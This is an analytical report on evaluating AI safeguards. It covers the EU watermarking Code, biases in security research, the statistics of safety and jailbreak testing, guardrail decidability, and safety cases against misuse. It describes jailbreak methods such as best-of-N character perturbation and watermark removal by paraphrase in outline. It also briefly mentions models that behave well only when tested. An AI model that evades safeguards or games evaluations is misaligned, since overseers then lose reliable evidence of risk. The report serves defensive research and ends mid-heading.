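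The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on June 10, describes how companies can meet this duty. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that if the Commission and a board of member states judge the Code adequate, signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign will have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

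Under the Code, no single marking technique is enough in most cases. It requires pictures, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs to carry both digitally signed metadata (a record attached to the file that reveals tampering) and a watermark in the content itself.

Suppose half of the copies of a picture lose their metadata as people share them, and a fifth lose their watermark. If the two losses are independent, only one copy in ten loses both (0.5 × 0.2), so using both layers helps. This calculation applies only to ordinary sharing, because someone who wants to hide where the picture came from will try to remove both.

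Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts very short text but requires a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens. The table lists the Code's main duties for such text alongside evidence on how well text watermarks perform.

| Duty | How the Code qualifies it | Evidence on text watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens | Accepts that detection may be less reliable than on very long text | Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of unedited watermarked prose at 200 tokens |
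| Keep the mark detectable after ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and repeated translation | "to the extent technically feasible" | Anthropic acknowledges that a full rewrite removes Claude's watermark |
| Assess resistance to deliberate removal and copying | The company chooses which threats are plausible | Harel-Canada and colleagues' best attacks removed three watermarks about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time |
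| Test before release, under realistic conditions | The company may use its own benchmarks until recognized ones exist | Outsiders who test a published method can't see the settings a company uses |

On the whole, the Code doesn't overstate the research. It lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results may be misleading, but requires them to lift the restriction once better detectors become standard. It also treats forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI generation without relying on a watermark, as too immature to meet the legal requirements. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the final version softened some of the first draft's duties and separated mandatory measures from voluntary ones.

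The Code is more optimistic about paraphrasing. It classes paraphrasing as typical processing, along with compressing or cropping a picture, and signatories must ensure that their marks survive such changes. Existing text watermarks can't do this reliably, so what the Code requires in practice depends mostly on the words "to the extent technically feasible". The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, writes that no technical solution currently meets all four of the law's criteria. The law firm Slaughter and May finds limited comfort in the Code's assumption that marks can survive as content moves between online platforms.

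The Code also sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must measure error rates on varied samples, preferably ones they didn't use in development, and must measure the same rates on edited and attacked content. These are good test instructions, but a company could follow them, find that its detector misses half of all paraphrased text, and argue that nothing better is feasible. Compliance with Article 50 is therefore weak evidence that anyone can recognize a company's text after editing.

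Summaries of the Code have already begun to omit its qualifications. Its measure titled "Non-removal of markings" requires signatories to try to preserve a file's existing metadata when their systems transform it, and to forbid users from tampering with that metadata. Munch (2026), writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says that signatories commit to making their marking solutions "non-removable to the best of their abilities", which turns a duty to preserve existing marks into an effort to create marks that nobody can remove. Munch also omits the condition of technical feasibility from the duty of robustness, though the Commission's web page on the Code keeps it.

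### What abstracts and papers leave out

The passage on distillation in the 2025 survey follows the original paper's abstract almost sentence by sentence, with the same figure and the same explanation. The abstract leaves out the weaker result on color photographs and the fact that the attack was not adapted to the defense. Someone who read only the abstract would have written much the same passage.

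Reading the whole paper doesn't always help. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences, covering tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. The reviewers didn't count a pitfall if the paper had corrected it or narrowed its claims to allow for it.

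Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. At least 90% used data that didn't fully represent the real problem, and 73% to some extent used information that would not be available in practice. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, and more than half relied on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found. For the rest, anyone citing the paper would have had to notice the missing condition themselves.

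An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how much a missing condition can matter. Researchers often train Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. A well-known detector trained this way had partly learned to recognize the store, and the web address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the malware also came from Google's store, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware that the detector missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one, so the missed malware had little effect on overall accuracy. A citation that gave only the accuracy would mislead a buyer even though the figure was correct.

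The 30 papers were representative examples, not a random sample, and most dealt with using AI for security rather than protecting AI models, so the percentages can't be applied to jailbreak defenses. But researchers whose work was reviewed gave the findings some support. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. All of them agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems, and 92% agreed that laboratory-only testing is common in the field.

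### Why corrections don't catch up

A researcher who corrects someone else's result often gets little credit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new training method looked better than a standard one only because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this and reported it only on Twitter. Carlini similarly said that people who break their own image defense after months of work have nothing to publish. Both accounts suggest that researchers have more reason to publish a success than to look for its limits.

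The largest machine learning conferences also generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after it is accepted and no procedure for attaching a correction, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. NeurIPS, one of those conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase in less than a decade. Reviewers have a few weeks to read them, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer.

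Published criticism may reach few of the people who read the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist, which has fifty times as many citations as a critique of it in a smaller journal. An influential paper normally attracts more citations than a comment on it, so this ratio doesn't show how many readers missed the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their case rests on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to criticism after publication.

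One proposal is for the main conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, dealt with a central claim and was constructive. The criticized paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that refutations have a harder time in review at the main conferences, because many reviewers don't care about the work under criticism and a few have connections to it. This is their answer to the possible objection that those conferences already accept important refutations. They concede that a special track for refutations might attract petty or hostile submissions, and that a refutation can be wrong. In one recent case, researchers announced that a defense against adversarial examples wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments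 and revised their claims.

The proposal would probably have helped with the image defense that Carlini broke in 2024, since he announced that break on a blog. More prestige is less likely to have helped with distillation, because Carlini and Wagner's break was already among the best-known results in the field. A link from the original paper to the break might have helped more, since people who read only the abstract would have seen it. Neither would have reached people who use MITRE's catalog, because its entry on distillation cites no paper.

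### Does the field reward defenses too little?

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) argues that journals and conferences publish more work on attacks than on defenses, which is not what one might expect if incentives push researchers to overstate defenses. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security into 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 in the 15 other surveys for which it could be calculated.

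The imbalance depends heavily on the venue. Security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for each defense paper in Zhang's collection, while three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) published slightly more defense papers than attack papers. The imbalance also depends on which reviews are included. Counting a paper once for each review that cites it gives 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out one review of certified robustness raises it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that the data describe what reviewers chose to cite, not everything the field produced.

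Zhang's account of the incentives is more persuasive than the count. An attack is worth publishing if it beats one version of one model, but a defense has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the models much less useful. Defense papers are also more likely to look wrong later, because someone may break the defense. A researcher who wants a safe publication therefore has good reason to work on attacks.

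Carlini reported that reviewers tend to reject papers that claim protection only against a limited attacker. If honest, qualified claims are hard to publish, researchers who work on defenses have a reason to make broader ones. Rewarding more defense papers without accepting narrower claims could therefore produce more overstated claims.

Findings about attacks can also be cited without their conditions. Zhang gives the example of an attack that reconstructs private training data from the updates a model sends during training. It often works best when each update comes from a single training example, which is an unusually favorable setting for the attacker. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar problem with widely reported warnings that AI models would quickly deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. The original experiments trained each new model only on the output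 of the one before. When other researchers mixed in real data, as developers would, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

### Is the shortage in defenses or in using them?

Zhang also considers the view that the field has plenty of ideas for defenses but puts too few of them into practice. A defense may slow a system down, cost too much or require changes to hardware. For example, an attacker can copy a neural network by measuring a chip's physical emissions, and preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which few university researchers can do. One review of attacks that copy models found no industry defenses against several of them, but companies may have good defenses that they don't publish.

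Zhang replies that private defenses give the field no shared knowledge of what works, and concludes that translation is only part of the problem. The answer is reasonable, but Zhang doesn't say which incentives should change.

Anthropic's experience with its classifiers supports the translation view. The prototype resisted attacks but refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, so much of the later work went into reducing refusals and the computing power required. That work would add little to a count of new defense ideas.

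Distillation passed from a paper into a government-backed catalog and a company's product guide, apparently without difficulty, because adding a technique to a list requires no engineering and no new test. Speeding up that process would only have spread a broken defense to more people. By contrast, Anthropic paid people to attack successive versions of its classifiers as it made them practical, so it gathered new evidence as the product changed.

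## How much can a test with no failures prove?

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak. How much this result proves depends on the number of trials and on how likely each trial was to expose a weakness. It does not show that there is no risk.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used public collection called AdvBench, and the model refuses them all. If each request independently has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

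> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 520 requests, the 95% upper bound is 3/520, or about 0.58%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it since the 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of them had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, yet the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

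The upper bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5n) as a best estimate. For 520 clean requests, that is about 0.08%, less than a seventh of the upper bound.

The bound also covers only failures the testers would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. In AI tests, another model often checks the answers for harm. If it detects only half of the harmful answers, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.15%.

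Even a low failure rate can produce many failures once a system has millions of users. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of passing the 520-request test, but it will fail about 100 times in a million similar requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful output, even if the model usually refuses it, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

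### Why the rule fails when an attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three assumes the 520 requests are random draws from everything the system will receive, but attackers look for inputs that work. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a filter. A test of 520 random phrasings will miss it 99.5% of the time, and the rule will then put the failure rate below 0.58%. An attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time, so the failure rate for that person is 100%.

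*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a model's average risk from its worst-case risk. Random samples can estimate the average, but finding the worst case requires a search. A weak search can miss it, as happened with many image defenses. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have detected harmful inputs if any existed.

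Attackers can also succeed much more often by repeating an attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization. Within 1,000 tries per request, it got OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to give harmful answers to 92.6% of 159 requests. A simple calculation based on the first 100 tries had predicted only 77.2%.

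That calculation was wrong because it assumed that any request that had failed 100 times would never succeed. By the rule of three, such a request could still have a 3% chance of success per try. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would succeed within 1,000 tries about 95% of the time. Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the chance of success varies across requests, allowing for very small chances, and predicted 89.4%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple calculation.

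### What a clean result does to the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how far a clean test should change an existing opinion about a system. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, each prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p_u, and under acceptable risk it does so with a lower probability, p_s. A test of n independent prompts comes out clean with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p_s)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

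> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The new odds of elevated risk are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts the odds have halved, and after 458 they have fallen tenfold. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance of elevated risk at about 9%.

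A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77, so someone who initially gave the higher rate a 50% chance would lower that only to about 44%. The rule of three doesn't separate the two rates either, since both are far below its bound of 0.58%.

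The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer:

| Elevated rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last column.

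Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only when the elevated rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Reanalyzing the same results can't raise that ceiling. A stricter definition of failure may help because testers will then see failures more often. For rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

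Under the formula, a test that finds one failure can still be evidence of lower risk. In 520 prompts, a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures on average, and a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. Exactly one failure therefore favors the lower rate and cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold. Kaur correctly describes a clean result in this situation as stronger evidence than a single failure, but this is easy to misread because both results favor the safer hypothesis. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure does count against the system and multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54. A reproducible failure also proves that the system can produce the harmful output, which clean prompts can't rule out however many there are.

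### Adaptive tests

One campaign by a skilled attacker may reveal more than thousands of benchmark prompts. To compare the two, Kaur replaces the failure rates with q₁, the chance that a test procedure breaks an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it breaks a safe one. q₀ can be above zero because "safe" here means acceptable risk, so a determined attacker may sometimes succeed, and because a judge may mistake a useless answer for a harmful one.

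Suppose a procedure breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. An unsuccessful attempt has probability 0.1 if the system is unsafe and 0.9 if it is safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1/9 and it cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds, so a ninefold cut is 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence when the elevated failure rate is 0.1%.

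The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in every row below, but the value of a failed attempt varies from a great deal to nothing:

| Breaks unsafe systems | Breaks safe systems | Likelihood ratio after one failed attempt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 50% | 0.20 | 2.32 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the procedure fails one time in ten regardless of what it attacks, so a failure is due to chance. An attack success rate covers only the first column.

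Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates for different systems or methods are comparable only if they measure the same kind of thing and measure it accurately. Otherwise, the comparison is like judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Jailbreak studies often differ in their requests, the number of tries they allow, and what the judge counts as success.

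Testers also need to count only independent attempts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each after reading the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different person or a fresh random seed, and carry over nothing from the first. The 183 people who actively attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers therefore provided at most 183 trials, however many messages they sent. None of them found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar attackers who would find one. In the later public challenge, 4 of 339 participants, or 1.2%, answered every question. The two tests used different systems and questions, but the comparison suggests that a clean result from 183 people rules out little when thousands may try.

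### Can anyone know the two rates?

To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur points out that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The control may also be easier to break than the system under test. A model that recognizes a test and behaves well only during it would make the procedure look more informative than it is.

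Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be safe, which is what the test is meant to establish. For example, the adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defenses succeeded against all twelve, so they can provide some evidence about q₁, but none of the twelve was a known safe system on which to measure q₀. When nobody can estimate q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, which understates the evidence.

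Even with good controls, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose testers have ten unsafe models and ten safe ones, and their procedure breaks nine of the unsafe models and one of the safe ones. The estimated rates are 90% and 10%, but the 95% intervals are about 55% to almost 100% for the unsafe models and almost 0% to about 45% for the safe ones. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, a failed attempt would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 and provide about a third of a bit of evidence. That combination is deliberately pessimistic, but a laboratory that reported the 3.17 bits implied by the point estimates would be claiming far more precision than its controls support. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

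The framework is still useful without exact values, because testers can use it to work out what to measure. If a laboratory reports that an attack failed but never tried the attack on a vulnerable model, readers can't tell whether the defense was strong or the test was broken.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench (2,100). The table gives the chance that a system with a given failure rate would complete a test of each size without a failure.

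| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

When the true failure rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are that large. When the rate is 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 prompts, and none of the suites has that many.

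Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more prompts than showing that a model rarely fails. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference, and the largest suite has a 59.3% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit measures the size of each test suite, not its quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates and applied the same ones to every suite. Two of the eight suites aren't designed to draw out harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight to support similar safety claims.

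The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for AdvBench. Zou, Wang and colleagues created it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by showing a language model five examples at a time and asking for more like them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) found that 24 of the 520 prompts were slight variations on a request for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the rest, so the 24 refusals provide much less evidence than refusals of 24 unrelated prompts.

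Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of responses by a design effect:

> effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153, and the bound is about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide because the correction comes from a formula for variance. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment to the margin of error for any evaluation with grouped questions. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which only a method that explicitly modeled the groups gave reliable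 intervals at every sample size tested.

Published results rarely include enough information to make these corrections. Anthropic reported in 2023 that 4 of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None described how strongly the results depended on one another.

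Even in larger and better-designed suites, the prompts might still not resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. This is unsurprising, because most users aren't trying to attack the chatbot. The relevant comparison would use messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

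### What the decidability theorem rules out

Testing can't prove that a filter never fails, but some filters can be perfect by design. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) gives a theorem about when this is possible. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and an exact guard as a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a language model can produce every finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden.

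If an algorithm that decides the policy exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To find out whether a string is forbidden, we can search through the model's prompts and random choices until some combination produces that string, then give the prompt and the string to the guard. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, and the guard's answer is always correct. Together, the search and the guard therefore decide the policy.

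A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on programs that delete a user's files is not. Adding an instruction to delete the files at the end of any harmless calculation produces a program that breaks the ban only if the calculation finishes. An algorithm that could always recognize banned programs could therefore determine whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

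For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Neither better engineering nor using a language model as the guard can remove this limit.

The theorem doesn't cover models with a maximum output length, and deployed models have one. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard could in principle be a complete list of the forbidden ones, though nobody may know how to write that list. Exact enforcement is also possible for some agents. If a monitor can check every action before it happens and block it, it can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions, because it only has to recognize the next action rather than predict what a program will do.

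A guard that gets infinitely many outputs wrong can still make mistakes very rarely in practice, because the model may almost never produce those outputs. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. This guard passes the permitted members of a large enough finite set of likely outputs and blocks everything else. They don't provide a general way to build such a guard.

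A low average error doesn't protect against attackers, who seek out the unlikely outputs that a guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

> expected loss ≥ share of uses by attackers × attackers' success rate × minimum loss per success

If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000, then the expected loss is at least $5 per use, no matter how well the guard handles ordinary requests. The theorem doesn't provide any of these three numbers. Developers have to estimate the attackers' success rate by testing, even for policies that a perfect guard could enforce.

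## What should a proposed fix have to show before it is called one?

When people call a safeguard a fix, they are making six separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Even a well-measured attack success rate supports only some of them. The list below is a synthesis, because no standard discussed here sets out all six.

1. The weakness is real. The attack has to work on the unprotected system and give the attacker something useful. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, have the developer confirm this with capability tests.
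2. The method works with ideal information. An oracle condition is good enough here, as in the experiments in *BehaviorBench*.
3. The method works with the information available in use. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why testers should give a defense only what the attacker sent. Kaur adds that the test inputs must represent those the system will receive.
4. The defense withstands adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to ask what attack could possibly defeat their defense, and then to show that it fails.
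5. The whole system is safer than without the defense, at an acceptable cost. Clymer and colleagues estimate how far safeguards lower expected harm, and Carlini and colleagues require accuracy figures for ordinary inputs.
6. The defense keeps working in the field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment, because people develop new jailbreaks after release.

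The test with ideal information is optional. A safeguard becomes a deployable mitigation once its developer has shown that it works on realistic inputs, still works when people adapt to it, and makes the whole system safer without unacceptable drawbacks. It remains one only while repeated tests confirm this.

### One guard model from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to stop people from using its chatbot to write scam messages. It builds a guard model that predicts which disguise a request uses and then classifies the request itself. All the figures are hypothetical, and the first three tests use the same 200 requests.

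| Claim | What the company finds | Strongest sentence it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | With no guard model, the chatbot answers 4 of the 200 requests in plain words and 120 in disguise | "Disguising 200 scam requests raised the share our chatbot answered from 2% to 60%." |
| It works with ideal information | 6 attacks succeed when engineers name each disguise | "If engineers named the disguise, our guard model cut successful attacks from 60% to 3%." |
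| It works with the information available in use | 24 attacks succeed when the guard model receives only the message | "On 200 attacks that nobody had designed to beat it, our guard model cut the success rate from 60% to 12%." |
| It withstands adaptive attack | 30 of 50 paid testers who know the design succeed within 40 hours | "Informed testers needed a median of 22 hours to succeed, up from half an hour, and 30 of 50 succeeded within 40 hours." |
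| The system is safer at an acceptable cost | In a month-long trial, confirmed scam messages fall from 300 to 120, and the guard model blocks 100 of 50,000 harmless requests | "In a one-month trial, our guard model cut the scam messages we found by 60% and blocked 0.2% of harmless requests." |
| It keeps working | Six monthly tests give similar results, apart from one published jailbreak | "The median time to succeed has stayed between 18 and 22 hours, except for nine days in June, when a published jailbreak cut it to one hour." |

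A company that advertised "97% protection" based on the test with ideal information would be crediting the guard model with the engineers' work.

The company can't claim from the adaptive test that its guard model withstands attack. Most of the informed testers beat it, and with only 50 of them, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. But the guard model did make successful attacks take much longer, which may be enough to discourage a scammer who can make easier money elsewhere.

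In the live trial, the company turned on the guard model for a random half of its users, and each half had ten million conversations. If the scam messages were independent of each other, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 51% to 68%. But one scammer may send dozens of messages, so the real uncertainty is larger. A disguise that works on the guard model may also work on the company's reviewers, in which case the true reduction is smaller. The company also can't claim to have reduced fraud, because a scammer who gives up on this chatbot may use another.

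After the trial, the company may call its guard model a deployable mitigation for scam requests, but it has no evidence about any other kind of request.

### Carlini and colleagues' checklist

The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 is the most demanding existing standard for how to attack a defense. Its most important items are stating a precise threat model, testing the complete defense against adaptive attacks, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, and releasing code and models.

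Other items on the list test the attack itself. Researchers should confirm that it beats a similar model with no defense, and that doubling its number of steps doesn't make it more successful. For a new attack, a suggested check is to build deliberately broken models and confirm that the attack succeeds against them. This is the positive control that Kaur finds missing from published AI safety tests.

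Releasing a defense's code spares evaluators from having to rebuild it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they examined in 2018 as they spent evaluating them. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they examined because the developers hadn't released the code, even after a request. Under the checklist, an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the threat model that the defense's developers stated.

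Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy them all, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy them all. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), added after the checklist appeared, illustrates the danger. It answers the items one by one, and the researchers had run several kinds of attack, including one designed for their own model. But their entry for "State a precise threat model" mostly lists components their defense lacks, such as a detector, and doesn't describe what the attacker wants or can do.

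The checklist has no item on what information the defense receives, so a test with an oracle condition could still pass it. It was also written for research papers on image classifiers and similar models, and it doesn't cover what happens after a product is released.

### The UK institute's principles and the example safety case

The UK AI Security Institute's process starts from the product and has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes those safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and explains why all this is enough. The safeguards can include much more than a filter, such as measures to keep attackers out altogether and to keep the other protections up to date.

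The institute recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence. But the developer writes the requirements and decides whether the evidence meets them, and the five steps include no pass mark. Static tests are one acceptable kind of evidence. A developer could therefore complete the process with a modest requirement and a weak test, though a competent outside reviewer should object.

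Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, show what a full justification might look like using a safety case. This is a structured argument that divides a broad claim, such as "this model's risk is below our limit", into smaller claims that tests or experts can support. Their example concerns amateurs with less than $30,000 who seek an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

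A paid red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds time to their score instead, because repeated bans would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

The developer then converts time into risk with this formula:

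> R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The safeguards change p(t) by making an attacker's work take longer. If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading them.

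Suppose 100 people a year attempt something that requires 100 answers from a model, and each person can use five answers a day. Without safeguards, each needs 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes half a day per answer, each needs another 50 days. If 30 of the 100 people would persist for 20 days but only 2 would persist for 70, the safeguards cut the number of successes from 30 to 2. If one of those people would have succeeded without any AI, the model now adds one success a year instead of 29.

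A universal jailbreak would remove most of the extra 50 days, so the developer also has to respond quickly. In the researchers' simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, and their hypothetical developer promises to act within one month. They acknowledge that this deadline is arbitrary. The approach doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the damage would be done before the developer could respond.

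Only this standard connects an attack result to a number for harm. That number is only as reliable as its inputs, and for many of the claims the listed evidence is "expert assessment". None of the claims concerns harmless requests that the safeguards refuse. The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models in May 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably. A developer would have to check for that ability again in every new model.

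### American guidance

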